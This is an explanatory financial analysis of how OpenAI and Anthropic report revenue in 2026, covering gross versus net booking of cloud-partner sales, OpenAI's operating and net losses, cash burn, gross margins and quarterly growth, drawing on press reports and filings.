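Some customers buy access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, which bills the customer and keeps part of the money. The AI company can report either the full price the customer paid (gross revenue) or only its own share (net revenue). Anthropic reports its cloud sales gross, while OpenAI reports some of its partner sales net. The claim that OpenAI's revenue was nearly $1 billion higher than Anthropic's in the first quarter is therefore based on figures measured in different ways.

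### Who counts as the seller

Under ASC 606, the American accounting standard for revenue, whether a company reports gross or net revenue depends on who controls the service before it reaches the customer. A company that controls the service is the "principal" and records the full price. A company that only arranges for someone else to provide it is an "agent" and records its fee. A shop that buys shoes for $80 and sells them for $100 is a principal with $100 of revenue. A website that arranges the same $100 sale for a shoemaker and keeps $20 is an agent with $20 of revenue.

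Control is harder to judge with software, so the standard lists signs that a company is the principal: it is mainly responsible for delivering the product, bears the loss if stock goes unsold, and sets the price. These signs can conflict. For example, when a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic has built the model, but Amazon supplies computers and collects the payment.

In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna said that whether a company reports gross or net revenue depends on who controls the relationship with the client and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. She said two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the arguments they make to the SEC.

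### A $100 sale, booked both ways

Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud company, which keeps $20. The AI company spends $40 on the computing that runs the model. These amounts are invented.

| | Booked gross | Booked net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cost of running the model | $40 | $40 |
| Partner's cut, booked as a sales cost | $20 | none |
| Profit on the sale | $40 | $40 |
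| Gross margin | 60% | 50% |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 40% | 50% |

The AI company makes $40 whether it books the sale gross or net. Booking it gross adds 25% to revenue and lowers the final margin. It also raises gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the service, because the company counts the partner's cut as a sales cost. If it counted the cut as a direct cost, gross margin would be 40%. To compare two companies' margins, a reader needs to know whether each one books the sale gross or net and whether it counts the cut as a sales cost or a direct cost.

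### How OpenAI and Microsoft share revenue

In early 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft each paid the other a share of revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, which summarises reporting by The Information. OpenAI paid 20% of its revenue to Microsoft, and received 20% of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models to customers of its cloud service, Azure.

OpenAI records direct API sales and sales through Azure differently. When a developer buys $100 of API use directly from OpenAI, the company records $100 of revenue, before deducting Microsoft's $20 share. When the developer spends the same $100 through Azure, OpenAI regards Microsoft as the main provider and records only the $20 it receives. The $5.7 billion includes revenue recorded both ways.

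OpenAI reports ChatGPT subscriptions and direct API sales in full, and these probably make up most of its business, so calling its reported revenue "net" is too simple. If the 20% payment to Microsoft applied to all of OpenAI's revenue, about $1.14 billion of the $5.7 billion went to Microsoft.

The Azure sales also affect OpenAI's margins. If Microsoft pays for the computing behind them, OpenAI has almost no direct costs against its $20, so its margin is close to 100%. If OpenAI booked the sale gross, it would show $100 of revenue, $80 of costs and a margin of 20%, with the same $20 of profit.

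The accounting policy appears to have stayed the same through the autumn. Axios in September and Mills in October described OpenAI as recording only its share of certain partner sales. Neither gave percentages, so the 20% rates may have changed since the first quarter.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic regards itself as the principal in its cloud sales. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) noted that the company books these sales gross in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company submits before listing its shares. Anthropic filed the form on 26 October.

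Reuters had obtained a confidential draft in September, with details for 2025. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article by 龙 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarises them. Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through Amazon's and Google's clouds, or 47% of its revenue, up from 11% in 2023. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million for this, or 16 cents per dollar of cloud sales. Anthropic counts the payments as spending on sales, marketing and partnerships.

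Anthropic justifies its accounting on the grounds that it sets the prices and delivers the service, two signs of a principal. Amazon and Google collect much of the money. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, 60% of which was due to arrive through the two cloud companies. But a company that controls a service is the principal even if another company collects the payments, as a shop is when its customers pay by card.

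According to 龙, Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had told investors and employees that the practice inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting standards and is the principal in these transactions.

Subtracting the partners' cuts would have lowered Anthropic's 2025 revenue by $351 million, or a little under 8%. At the same rate, it would take about $5 billion off the $65 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic announced in July 2026. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances gave Axios a similar estimate in September, saying that reporting net would reduce revenue by 6% to 10%.

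The rate for 2026 is less certain because Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each cloud company or earns through each, as Strauss and O'Reilly complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026). But figures from the S-1 give an upper limit for the overall rate. Cloud marketplaces accounted for 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), which is about $7.8 billion. Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the same period, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. If all of that had gone to the cloud companies, they would have kept 41 cents of each dollar sold through their marketplaces. The true figure must be lower, because the $3.17 billion also covers Anthropic's own marketing and sales.

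Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, written before the S-1 became public, predicted that SEC officials would look closely at whether Anthropic was a principal or an agent. Anthropic kept its method in the public filing, though that doesn't mean the SEC approved it. The SEC normally publishes its correspondence with a company after a review, and this should show Anthropic's reasoning in more detail.

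### Did OpenAI lead by nearly $1 billion?

Anthropic's revenue was $4.731 billion in the first quarter and $11.555 billion in the second, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue grew 144% in the second quarter, to 2.44 times the first-quarter figure, so the first-half total was 3.44 times that figure. Dividing the $16.3 billion total by 3.44 gives about $4.7 billion, which matches the first-quarter revenue.

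OpenAI therefore led by nearly $1 billion on revenue as each company reports it, but using one method for both would widen the lead. One way is to convert Anthropic's cloud sales to net revenue. If 48% of its first-quarter revenue came through cloud companies that kept 16% of those sales, their cuts were about $360 million. Anthropic's net revenue would then be $4.37 billion and OpenAI's lead $1.33 billion. If the cuts were instead 6% to 10% of Anthropic's total revenue, the range from Axios' source, the lead would be between $1.25 billion and $1.44 billion.

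Converting OpenAI's partner sales to gross revenue instead could make a much bigger difference. Anthropic keeps about 84 cents of each dollar that customers spend through a cloud company, while OpenAI received only 20 cents from Azure. For every $100 million that OpenAI recorded from Azure, customers had paid Microsoft $500 million. Counting those sales in full would add $400 million to OpenAI's revenue and its lead.

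OpenAI has not published its revenue from Azure for the quarter, so outsiders cannot calculate its lead on a gross basis. If that revenue was $100 million, the lead would be about $1.4 billion, and if it was $500 million, about $3 billion. Later in the year, investors tried to convert the two companies' figures to a common basis but concluded that they did not have enough information, according to 董's *万亿估值背后的"数字口径游戏*, an account of Bloomberg's reporting.

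OpenAI's lead nearly disappears if we subtract the shares paid to Microsoft and the cloud companies. If OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of all its revenue, it kept $4.56 billion of the $5.7 billion. Anthropic kept about $4.37 billion after the cloud companies' cuts, $0.2 billion less. This isn't a common accounting method, because OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions itself and is right to record the full price. But it is a better guide to how much money each company had left for computing, staff and research.

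### The $70 billion and the $50 billion

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $70 billion. CNBC reported $68 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times, citing documents that OpenAI had shared with its financial backers, reported that annualised revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September.

Citing anonymous sources, Mills soon reported that OpenAI had tried to "gross up" its revenue, or add back the part of each sale that the partner keeps, because investors wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's. The $50 billion figure followed OpenAI's usual method, and the higher one included the full value of partner sales.

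It is not entirely clear what those partner sales were. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* reports that CNBC's source mentioned partnerships "with companies like chipmaker Nvidia". Nvidia is not an obvious reseller of OpenAI's models, and the other accounts refer to cloud partners or Microsoft. The newspaper may have garbled the explanation, or OpenAI may have added back more than cloud sales.

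Technology shares fell on the day of the Financial Times report. The Nasdaq lost 1.25%, its worst day since mid-August, and the broader S&P 500 lost 0.5%, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. Shares in companies that depend on AI developers' spending fell further. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost 8%; Oracle, which has large computing contracts with OpenAI, lost 5.5%; and Nvidia lost 2.9%. Wheatley notes that both indexes had opened lower before the declines accelerated, so the report was probably not the only cause.

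The fall made more sense for some companies than for others. Oracle needs OpenAI to pay its bills, and OpenAI can't pay them with money that Microsoft keeps, so the lower figure was the relevant one for Oracle. Shareholders who had believed the higher figure had reason to worry. Nvidia sells chips to many companies, including the cloud companies that resell OpenAI's models. Its sales depend more on customers' total spending on AI, which had not changed.

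Critics saw the $70 billion as misleading. According to Hürriyet Daily News' summary of the Financial Times report, OpenAI was bringing in about $20 billion less than investors "had been led to believe". 董 reports that Mark Luschini, chief investment strategist at the financial firm Janney Montgomery Scott, complained more broadly that it was very hard to invest when such an important company was to some extent a black box.

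Others saw only a difference in accounting method. Mills pointed out that both companies' accounting complies with American rules. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, told Bloomberg that gross and net reporting were both acceptable in principle, as long as each company was consistent and gave investors as much clarity as possible. He thought the focus on annualised revenue was a mistake, and compared it to studying a kindergarten child's report card.

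Damodaran's standard is a good one, but OpenAI may not have met it. The company used one method for its accounts and another for the September figure, which is inconsistent unless it clearly labelled the change. If investors asked for a grossed-up number, as Mills' sources said, they presumably knew what they were getting, and the confusion arose when the number reached the press without its label. If OpenAI presented the number to other investors without explanation, the criticism is fair. Public reporting doesn't establish which happened.

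Reporters had reason to doubt the $70 billion figure. On 3 September, Axios had described OpenAI as on track to exceed $40 billion in annualised revenue, so $70 billion would have meant a rise of about three-quarters within weeks.

OpenAI's later results support the explanation that the two numbers measured different things. According to Wheatley, the company told investors that its annualised revenue had grown 77% in the third quarter. If it ended September at $50 billion, it had started July at about $28 billion. With steady growth, annualised revenue would have averaged $39 billion, which gives $9.8 billion for the quarter, close to the $10 billion that OpenAI later reported. If it had grown from $28 billion to $68 billion, revenue for the quarter would have been about $12 billion, so the $50 billion figure is the one that matches OpenAI's accounts.

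OpenAI tried to reassure investors the next day with a revenue target, according to the headline of Rao's *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target* (2026). The company expected annualised revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to 董. This target was close to the disputed September figure, so anyone who missed the difference in method could easily confuse the two.

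The episode also gives a rough idea of the partner sales missing from OpenAI's revenue figure. Grossing up raised annualised revenue by 36%, from $50 billion to $68 billion. If the same percentage had applied in the first quarter, OpenAI's gross revenue would have been about $7.8 billion, $3 billion more than Anthropic's. This is only an illustration, because partner sales may have grown at a different rate from the rest of the business and the terms with partners may have changed.

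### Anthropic's lead since April

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter, with revenue of $11.6 billion against $6.7 billion. It was the first quarter in which OpenAI trailed, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, although Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%.

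The evidence for Anthropic's results is stronger than the evidence for OpenAI's. Anthropic added its third-quarter results to its S-1 on 2 November. They are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, but Anthropic is legally responsible for what it files. OpenAI's results have reached the public only through leaks.

The table shows the two conversions for all three quarters, assuming that Anthropic's partners keep 16% of the 48% of revenue that comes through them and that grossing up adds 36% to OpenAI's revenue.

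| Quarter of 2026 | As reported | Anthropic's cloud sales net | OpenAI's partner sales gross |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | OpenAI by $1.0 billion | OpenAI by $1.3 billion | OpenAI by $3.0 billion |
| Second | Anthropic by $4.9 billion | Anthropic by $4.0 billion | Anthropic by $2.4 billion |
| Third | Anthropic by $7.0 billion | Anthropic by $5.7 billion | Anthropic by $3.4 billion |

Counting both companies' revenue the same way would have increased OpenAI's lead in the first quarter. It reduces Anthropic's lead afterwards but probably doesn't reverse it. For OpenAI to match Anthropic in the third quarter, counting partner sales in full would have had to add $7 billion to its revenue. If OpenAI still received 20% of those sales, about $1.7 billion, or 17%, of its $10 billion in revenue would have had to come from partners. The October figures imply about 9% on the same assumption.

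Annualised figures lead to the same conclusion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion a year, which matches OpenAI's grossed-up figure for the end of September. But Anthropic's figure averages three months in which its sales were probably still rising, so by the end of September Anthropic was probably ahead even on the measure that favoured OpenAI most.

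## Gross margin, operating loss, net loss and cash burn

OpenAI spent about $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $5.7 billion. Reports of its loss range from $3.7 billion, which isn't actually a loss figure, to $21.3 billion, because they use different measures.

The figures in the table come from shareholder documents that The Information described in June and that 龙 summarises in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. Gross profit and other running costs are calculated from the other figures by subtraction.

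| First quarter of 2026 | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.7 billion | Earned from customers |
| Cost of revenue | $3.5 billion | Direct cost of delivering the service, mainly inference |
| Gross profit | $2.2 billion | Revenue minus cost of revenue |
| Research and development | $8.6 billion | Training, experiments and researchers' pay |
| Other running costs | $2.9 billion | Mostly sales, marketing and administration |
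| Operating loss | $9.3 billion | All running costs minus revenue |
| Revaluation of investor rights | $12.4 billion | A loss on paper, with no cash paid |
| Net loss | $21.3 billion | The final loss, after interest and revaluations |
| Cash burn | $3.7 billion | Cash used up, not counting money raised from investors |

Gross margin was 39%, up from 33% a year earlier.

### From a $7 billion loss to a $21 billion loss

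The smallest loss figure is the adjusted operating loss. In May, The Information reported an adjusted operating margin of -122%, which is a loss of $6.95 billion on $5.7 billion in revenue. The main cost this excludes is stock-based compensation, or pay in shares instead of cash. That was a little over $2.3 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Including it gives the operating loss of $9.3 billion.

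Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $400,000 for a year's work. OpenAI records a cost of $100,000 each quarter but pays no cash. The existing owners bear the cost, because each now owns a slightly smaller part of the company. Excluding this cost brings the loss closer to what OpenAI spent in cash. But the shares are a real cost of running the company, because the engineer would presumably want more cash without them. The adjustment can also turn a loss into a profit. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million but an adjusted operating margin of 15%, Dina reports.

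When the -122% figure appeared, Zitron pointed out that The Information had not said whether the figure included training costs, or what it excluded besides staff shares. Based on the June figures, the adjusted loss must include training, because research and development made up most of OpenAI's costs and the loss would be far below $7 billion without it. In the same figures, staff shares account for almost all of the difference between the adjusted and unadjusted losses, leaving at most about $0.2 billion for other exclusions.

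The net loss is more than twice the operating loss because OpenAI had given investors rights that could turn into shares, and those rights became more valuable. If an investor has the right to buy a share for $100 and the share is worth $150, OpenAI lists the $50 difference as a liability. If the share rises to $180, the liability rises to $80 and OpenAI records a $30 loss, although it has paid nobody. The net loss is therefore a poor guide to how the business is doing, since it can grow when investors value the company more highly.

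Without the revaluation, the net loss would have been $8.9 billion, or $0.4 billion less than the operating loss. Interest income probably explains the difference. OpenAI started the quarter with $40 billion in cash and securities, which would earn $0.4 billion in three months at 4% a year.

The same revaluation distorted the audited accounts for 2025, where it came to $41.55 billion. The net loss that year was $60.35 billion, but Zitron's headline figure was $38.5 billion, because the accounts assigned the other $21.8 billion to minority owners within the group. This step divides the loss among different owners without removing any costs, although Zitron describes it as removing them.

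The nearly eightfold rise in losses in his headline is from $5.09 billion in 2024 to $38.5 billion in 2025. The operating loss, a much better measure of how OpenAI's business had changed, grew from $8.78 billion to $20.92 billion, or 2.4 times its 2024 level. TechSpot, by contrast, understated the 2025 loss without the revaluation as "closer to $8 billion". Subtracting $41.55 billion from $60.35 billion leaves $18.8 billion.

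### Why cash burn was only $3.7 billion

OpenAI burned $5.6 billion less cash than it lost on operations. Stock compensation for staff accounts for $2.3 billion of the gap, and interest may account for another $0.4 billion. The reports on the documents do not explain the remaining roughly $2.9 billion.

Several ordinary things could explain why OpenAI's cash burn was smaller than its loss. Customers who paid for a year in advance brought in cash that OpenAI had not yet counted as revenue. OpenAI may also have used computing power in March and paid for it in April. At the end of 2025 it owed Microsoft $3.64 billion, about two and a half months of its spending with Microsoft that year. Some costs may also have been depreciation, which spreads the price of equipment over the years a company uses it. On the other hand, OpenAI may have bought equipment during the quarter that will appear as a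 cost only later. That would have increased cash burn, so the other factors would have to account for more than the observed gap.

OpenAI will never have to pay cash for the shares it gave to staff, but it will have to pay its suppliers. If unpaid supplier bills explain most of the $2.9 billion, cash burn was low partly because OpenAI had not yet paid them. OpenAI's forecast is consistent with that. It expected to burn $25 billion in 2026, according to 龙, or an average of $7.1 billion in each remaining quarter. But the forecast may simply reflect plans to spend more.

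News reports often confuse cash burn with a loss. Briefs' *OpenAI Lost $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) presents the quarter's cash burn as a loss in its title. Other reports treat the $3.7 billion as the quarter's costs, but costs that low would have left OpenAI with a $2 billion profit. In May, The Decoder described a loss as cash burn when it wrote that OpenAI had "burned through $1.22 per dollar earned". OpenAI's adjusted loss was $1.22 per dollar of revenue, and its cash burn was 65 cents.

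OpenAI's direct cost per dollar of revenue fell from 67 to 61 cents in a year, so if revenue tripled, the cost of revenue rose about 2.7 times. The Next Web correctly reported that revenue and cash burn had both tripled, but wrongly concluded that the cost of producing the revenue had grown at the same rate.

Cash burn had not improved relative to revenue. *OpenAI’s First Half Results*, by Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, reported that OpenAI burned $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025 on revenue of $4.3 billion, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue.

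### Does OpenAI make money on each answer?

OpenAI's defenders often argue that it makes money each time it answers a customer and loses money only on research. According to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have suggested that each model also earns back its own development costs, and that the companies show losses because they are already paying for a bigger model.

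If the defence is right, OpenAI could eliminate its losses by growing, because every new customer would add to gross profit while the cost of training a model stays the same however many people use it. If OpenAI instead loses money on the average customer, growth increases its losses.

The defence works only if the cost of revenue includes everything OpenAI spends on answering users, gross profit covers all costs other than research, and OpenAI can cut research without losing its customers. The audited accounts published by Zitron allow a partial test. In the table, the margins and gross profit are calculated from the other figures.

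| | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Gross profit | $1.05 billion | $5.57 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% | 39% |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | $8.6 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | Not reported |
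| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | Not reported |
| Total costs | $12.48 billion | $34 billion | $15 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion | $9.3 billion |

People drew opposite conclusions from these accounts. Zitron called the losses "astronomical" and saw no clear route to a sustainable business. In *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that Zitron had refuted his own long-standing claim that OpenAI loses money on inference. The accounts showed OpenAI's revenue well above its cost of revenue in both years.

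Zitron's earlier position rested partly on another leak. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* put inference spending at $748 million in the second quarter of 2024 and $1.005 billion in the third, against revenue of at least $548 million and $696 million, minimums calculated from payments to Microsoft. The same article cites press reports of higher revenue, about $283 million a month in the second quarter and $300 million in August, or roughly $850 million and $900 million a quarter. On those figures, revenue exceeded inference spending in the second quarter and fell short in the third, so the leak was never strong evidence of large losses on inference.

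Goedecke reached a similar conclusion to Lovely's from the price of hardware. An Nvidia A100 chip costs about $20,000. Spread over five years of use, that gives an inference cost of about $1 per million tokens, while OpenAI charged $4.50 per million tokens from GPT-5.4-mini, one of its smaller models. The calculation makes profitable inference plausible, but it can't establish OpenAI's margin, because outsiders don't know how large the company's models are and $4.50 is well above the average API price, estimated earlier at 85 cents per million tokens for the first quarter. That average includes the text customers sent, which is cheaper to process than the replies.

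### Who pays for the free answers?

About 94% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing. A company could record the cost of answering them in cost of revenue, as part of delivering the service, or in sales and marketing, as a way to attract subscribers. The choice doesn't change the operating loss, but it can change gross margin a great deal.

Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it on paying users. That leaves about $4 billion for everyone else. OpenAI has an internal "compute margin", which Fortune (2025) describes as the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. The figures in Sevilla and colleagues imply a compute margin of about 66% for 2025. The audited accounts give a gross margin of 43%, and Sacra gives 33%. All three could be correct, since they leave out different costs.

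Zitron suspects that OpenAI counted the cost of free answers as sales and marketing to improve its gross margin. He found the $5.73 billion sales and marketing expense suspiciously large, more than Coca-Cola's annual marketing budget, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI“57亿美元销售费用”，比可口可乐还多，可能把毛利率“做高”了*.

There is some evidence for this. Sacra puts inference at $8.4 billion in 2025, but the audited cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, so OpenAI seems to have recorded at least $0.9 billion of inference under another expense. Sevilla and colleagues had already noticed that reports of OpenAI's 2024 marketing costs disagreed. One gave $300 million and another implied more than $1 billion, and they guessed that the larger figure included the cost of serving free users. The audited figure turned out to be $1.11 billion. The 2025 amounts are also consistent with this explanation. If OpenAI counts Microsoft's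 revenue share (about $2.6 billion at 20%) as a direct cost, that share and inference for paying users add up to $7.1 billion, which would be nearly all of the cost of revenue.

There is also good evidence against it. The Information reported in April 2026 that OpenAI includes free users' inference in its cost of revenue by default. Microsoft also received $6.05 billion of the $7.5 billion cost of revenue, but only $527 million of the sales and marketing spending. If sales and marketing contained $4 billion of inference, nearly all of it must have run on other companies' computers, which is possible but would be odd because Microsoft was OpenAI's main supplier.

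OpenAI's 2025 gross margin depends on how much inference it recorded as marketing. Moving $0.9 billion from marketing to the cost of revenue would lower the margin from 43% to 36%, and moving $4 billion would lower it to 12%. Moving the entire $5.73 billion would lower it to -1%, which means that OpenAI would have almost broken even on serving its users. Some of that money must have gone on real sales and marketing, because OpenAI has a sales team and bought a Super Bowl advertisement. So unless it also recorded a lot of inference as research, OpenAI earned more from its users in 2025 than it spent on answering them.

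Lovely is therefore probably right about inference as a whole, though the margin could be much lower than 43%. The first quarter of 2026 looks similar, since its $2.2 billion gross profit would disappear only if three-quarters of the $2.9 billion in other running costs were actually inference costs.

OpenAI still doesn't make money on every answer. It spends part of what it makes on paid answers on free ones, and it can lose money on paying customers who use the service heavily. TechSpot claimed in a June headline that a $200 subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000 if used to its full potential. The $14,000 appears to be the API price of the same tokens, so OpenAI's cost would be lower, but probably still far above $200. Subscribers who ask a few questions a week make up for these losses, and OpenAI can impose usage limits.

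The rise in gross margin from 33% to 39% is probably real, because OpenAI presumably used the same method for both quarters in its shareholder documents. The 39% may not include the same costs as the audited 43% for 2025, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily show a fall.

### Would OpenAI be profitable without research?

OpenAI would have lost money in the first quarter even if it had spent nothing on research and development. Without that $8.6 billion expense, its $9.3 billion operating loss would have been $0.7 billion, because gross profit did not cover sales, marketing and administration. The same calculation gives a loss of $1.0 billion for 2024 and $1.7 billion for 2025.

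The shortfall is fairly small, though, and has shrunk from 26% of revenue in 2024 to 12%. It also includes the value of shares given to staff outside research. If those shares were worth $0.7 billion or more, the business outside research covered its cash costs. Sevilla and colleagues similarly estimated an operating margin of about -5% for late 2025, before research and Microsoft's revenue share, with a plausible range from -30% to 10%.

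The larger problem is that OpenAI has to keep doing research. Sevilla and colleagues examined whether gross profit during GPT-5's time as OpenAI's main model, from August to December 2025, covered the cost of developing it. They counted all of OpenAI's revenue in those four months, about $6 billion, and estimated a gross profit of $2 billion. That was well short of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release.

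The audited accounts, published later, make the result worse. They show that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, while the estimate assumed $15 billion. If GPT-5's research and development cost rose in proportion, it would be $6.4 billion. The audited gross margin of 43% would also raise gross profit, but only to $2.6 billion.

OpenAI had little time to recoup what it spent on GPT-5, since by one account Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the base model within three months. If OpenAI had stopped training then, it could have kept selling GPT-5 for a while at a healthy gross margin, but customers would have had more and more reason to leave. In this respect research is more like maintaining a factory than building a second one, so some critics would count it as a direct cost. Counting the whole research budget this way would lower the 2025 gross margin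 from 43% to -104%.

That goes too far. Some of the work on GPT-5 also helped OpenAI build later models, so charging all of it to GPT-5 overstates that model's cost. More importantly, research costs don't automatically rise with the number of customers, whereas inference costs do, so a company with enough revenue can keep training new models and still make money. Anthropic did this in the third quarter on the adjusted measure, with revenue of $17 billion.

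OpenAI's profitability depends mainly on whether its gross profit can grow faster than its research budget. At a 39% gross margin, it would have needed almost $30 billion in revenue in the first quarter to cover its other costs, more than five times its actual revenue. Research and development spending fell from 211% of revenue in 2024 to 147% in 2025 as OpenAI grew, but was 151% in the first quarter of 2026.

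### Margins and losses in later quarters

The Wall Street Journal reported adjusted operating losses for the next two quarters, so those figures should be compared with the $6.95 billion, not the $9.3 billion. Adjusted costs equal revenue plus the adjusted operating loss.

| Quarter of 2026 | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted costs | $12.65 billion | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
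| Adjusted operating loss | $6.95 billion | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | -122% | -150% | -109% |

From the first quarter to the third, revenue rose about 75%, or $4.3 billion, while adjusted costs rose about 65%, or $8.25 billion. The loss per dollar of revenue therefore fell from $1.22 to $1.09, but the total loss grew by more than half because costs started at more than twice revenue.

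This is why headlines about the third quarter could report both a better margin and a bigger loss. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) gives both measures. For the loss to shrink in dollars, OpenAI's costs would have to grow less than half as fast as its revenue. From third-quarter levels, a 10% increase in revenue would add $1 billion, and a 5% increase in costs would offset all of it.

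All of the improvement came in the third quarter. In the second quarter, costs rose 33% while revenue rose 18%, so each extra dollar of revenue came with more than $4 of extra costs. In the third, costs rose 24% while revenue rose 49%, and the extra costs fell to about $1.24 per extra dollar of revenue. One quarter of improvement is not enough to establish a trend.

The reports do not give gross margins for these quarters, so outsiders can't tell whether inference became cheaper or research grew more slowly. OpenAI cut its prices during the year, which would have lowered its gross margin unless the cost of each answer fell at least as much. Sacra reports a projection of $14.1 billion for inference in 2026. The first quarter's cost of revenue was about a quarter of that, so OpenAI could stay within the projection only if its quarterly costs barely rose as it grew during the rest of the year.

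The third-quarter loss also leaves out $2.6 billion in shares for staff, according to 金融界, which warns against treating the loss as cash spent. With the shares included, the operating loss was about $13.5 billion, up from $9.3 billion in the first quarter.

In May Zitron calculated that OpenAI would lose $36.6 billion in 2026 if it reached its $30 billion revenue goal with the margin still at -122%. This straight-line projection is crude but has been fairly accurate so far. Over the first three quarters, the adjusted loss was about $28 billion on revenue of $22.4 billion, or $1.25 per dollar of revenue. If the fourth-quarter loss matches the third quarter's, the full-year loss will be about $39 billion, although revenue will probably also be higher than Zitron assumed.

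## Growth before and after the quarter

OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about three times what it was a year earlier, but only about 16% higher than in the previous quarter. Year-over-year growth covers twelve months, so it can stay high well after a business has slowed down. Quarter-over-quarter growth shows a slowdown sooner, but a single product launch can distort it.

### Quarter by quarter

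The audited accounts give revenue only for whole years, $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. Estimates for the quarters of 2025 have to come from other reports.

First-quarter revenue tripled in a year, according to a report by The Information based on shareholder documents, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026* and The Decoder both repeat. That puts revenue for the first quarter of 2025 at about $1.9 billion. Reuters reported revenue of $4.3 billion for the first half of 2025, which leaves about $2.4 billion for the second quarter.

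The claim that revenue tripled is plausible. OpenAI was growing in early 2025, so the first quarter must have brought in less than half of the first half's $4.3 billion. That means revenue a year later was at least 2.65 times as high. Monthly revenue rose from $500 million at the start of 2025 to $1 billion by July, which suggests that first-quarter revenue was about $1.75 billion and grew to 3.3 times that a year later.

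The second half of 2025 is harder to divide into quarters. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, says that revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly three times the figure a year earlier. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), also citing Bloomberg, puts the multiple at about 2.6. The table uses 2.6, which gives $3.8 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and $4.9 billion for the fourth. Reading "nearly three times" as 2.9 would give $3.4 billion and $5.3 billion, which is less believable. $5.3 billion is almost exactly a quarter's revenue at the rate OpenAI had reached by the end of December, and a growing company should earn less than that over the whole quarter.

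| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the quarter | Multiple of a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $1.9 billion (estimate) | | |
| Second, 2025 | $2.4 billion (estimate) | About 25% | |
| Third, 2025 | $3.8 billion (estimate) | About 60% | |
| Fourth, 2025 | $4.9 billion (estimate) | About 30% | |
| First, 2026 | $5.7 billion | About 16% | 3.0 |
| Second, 2026 | $6.7 billion | 18% | 2.8 |
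| Third, 2026 | $10.0 billion | 49% | 2.6 |

OpenAI's revenue tripled in a year, an average growth rate of 32% a quarter. Most of that increase came in 2025, and by the fourth quarter of that year revenue was already about 2.6 times its first-quarter level. In the first half of 2026, revenue grew at about half the average rate.

### The argument that growth had stalled

In May, sceptics mostly pointed to ChatGPT's user numbers. ChatGPT averaged about 905 million weekly active users in the first quarter, short of the one billion OpenAI had aimed to reach by the end of 2025. Digital Today reported that the number had stopped rising after passing 920 million in late February. Meanwhile, Google was building its Gemini models into its search engine, which has billions of users.

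The user figures are weaker evidence of a stall than they look, because when a number rises during a quarter, its average is normally below its peak. If weekly users had climbed from 880 million to 920 million by the end of February and then stayed there, the average would have been about 907 million. Digital Today also noted that the March figure was not yet confirmed, so the plateau was at most a few weeks old.

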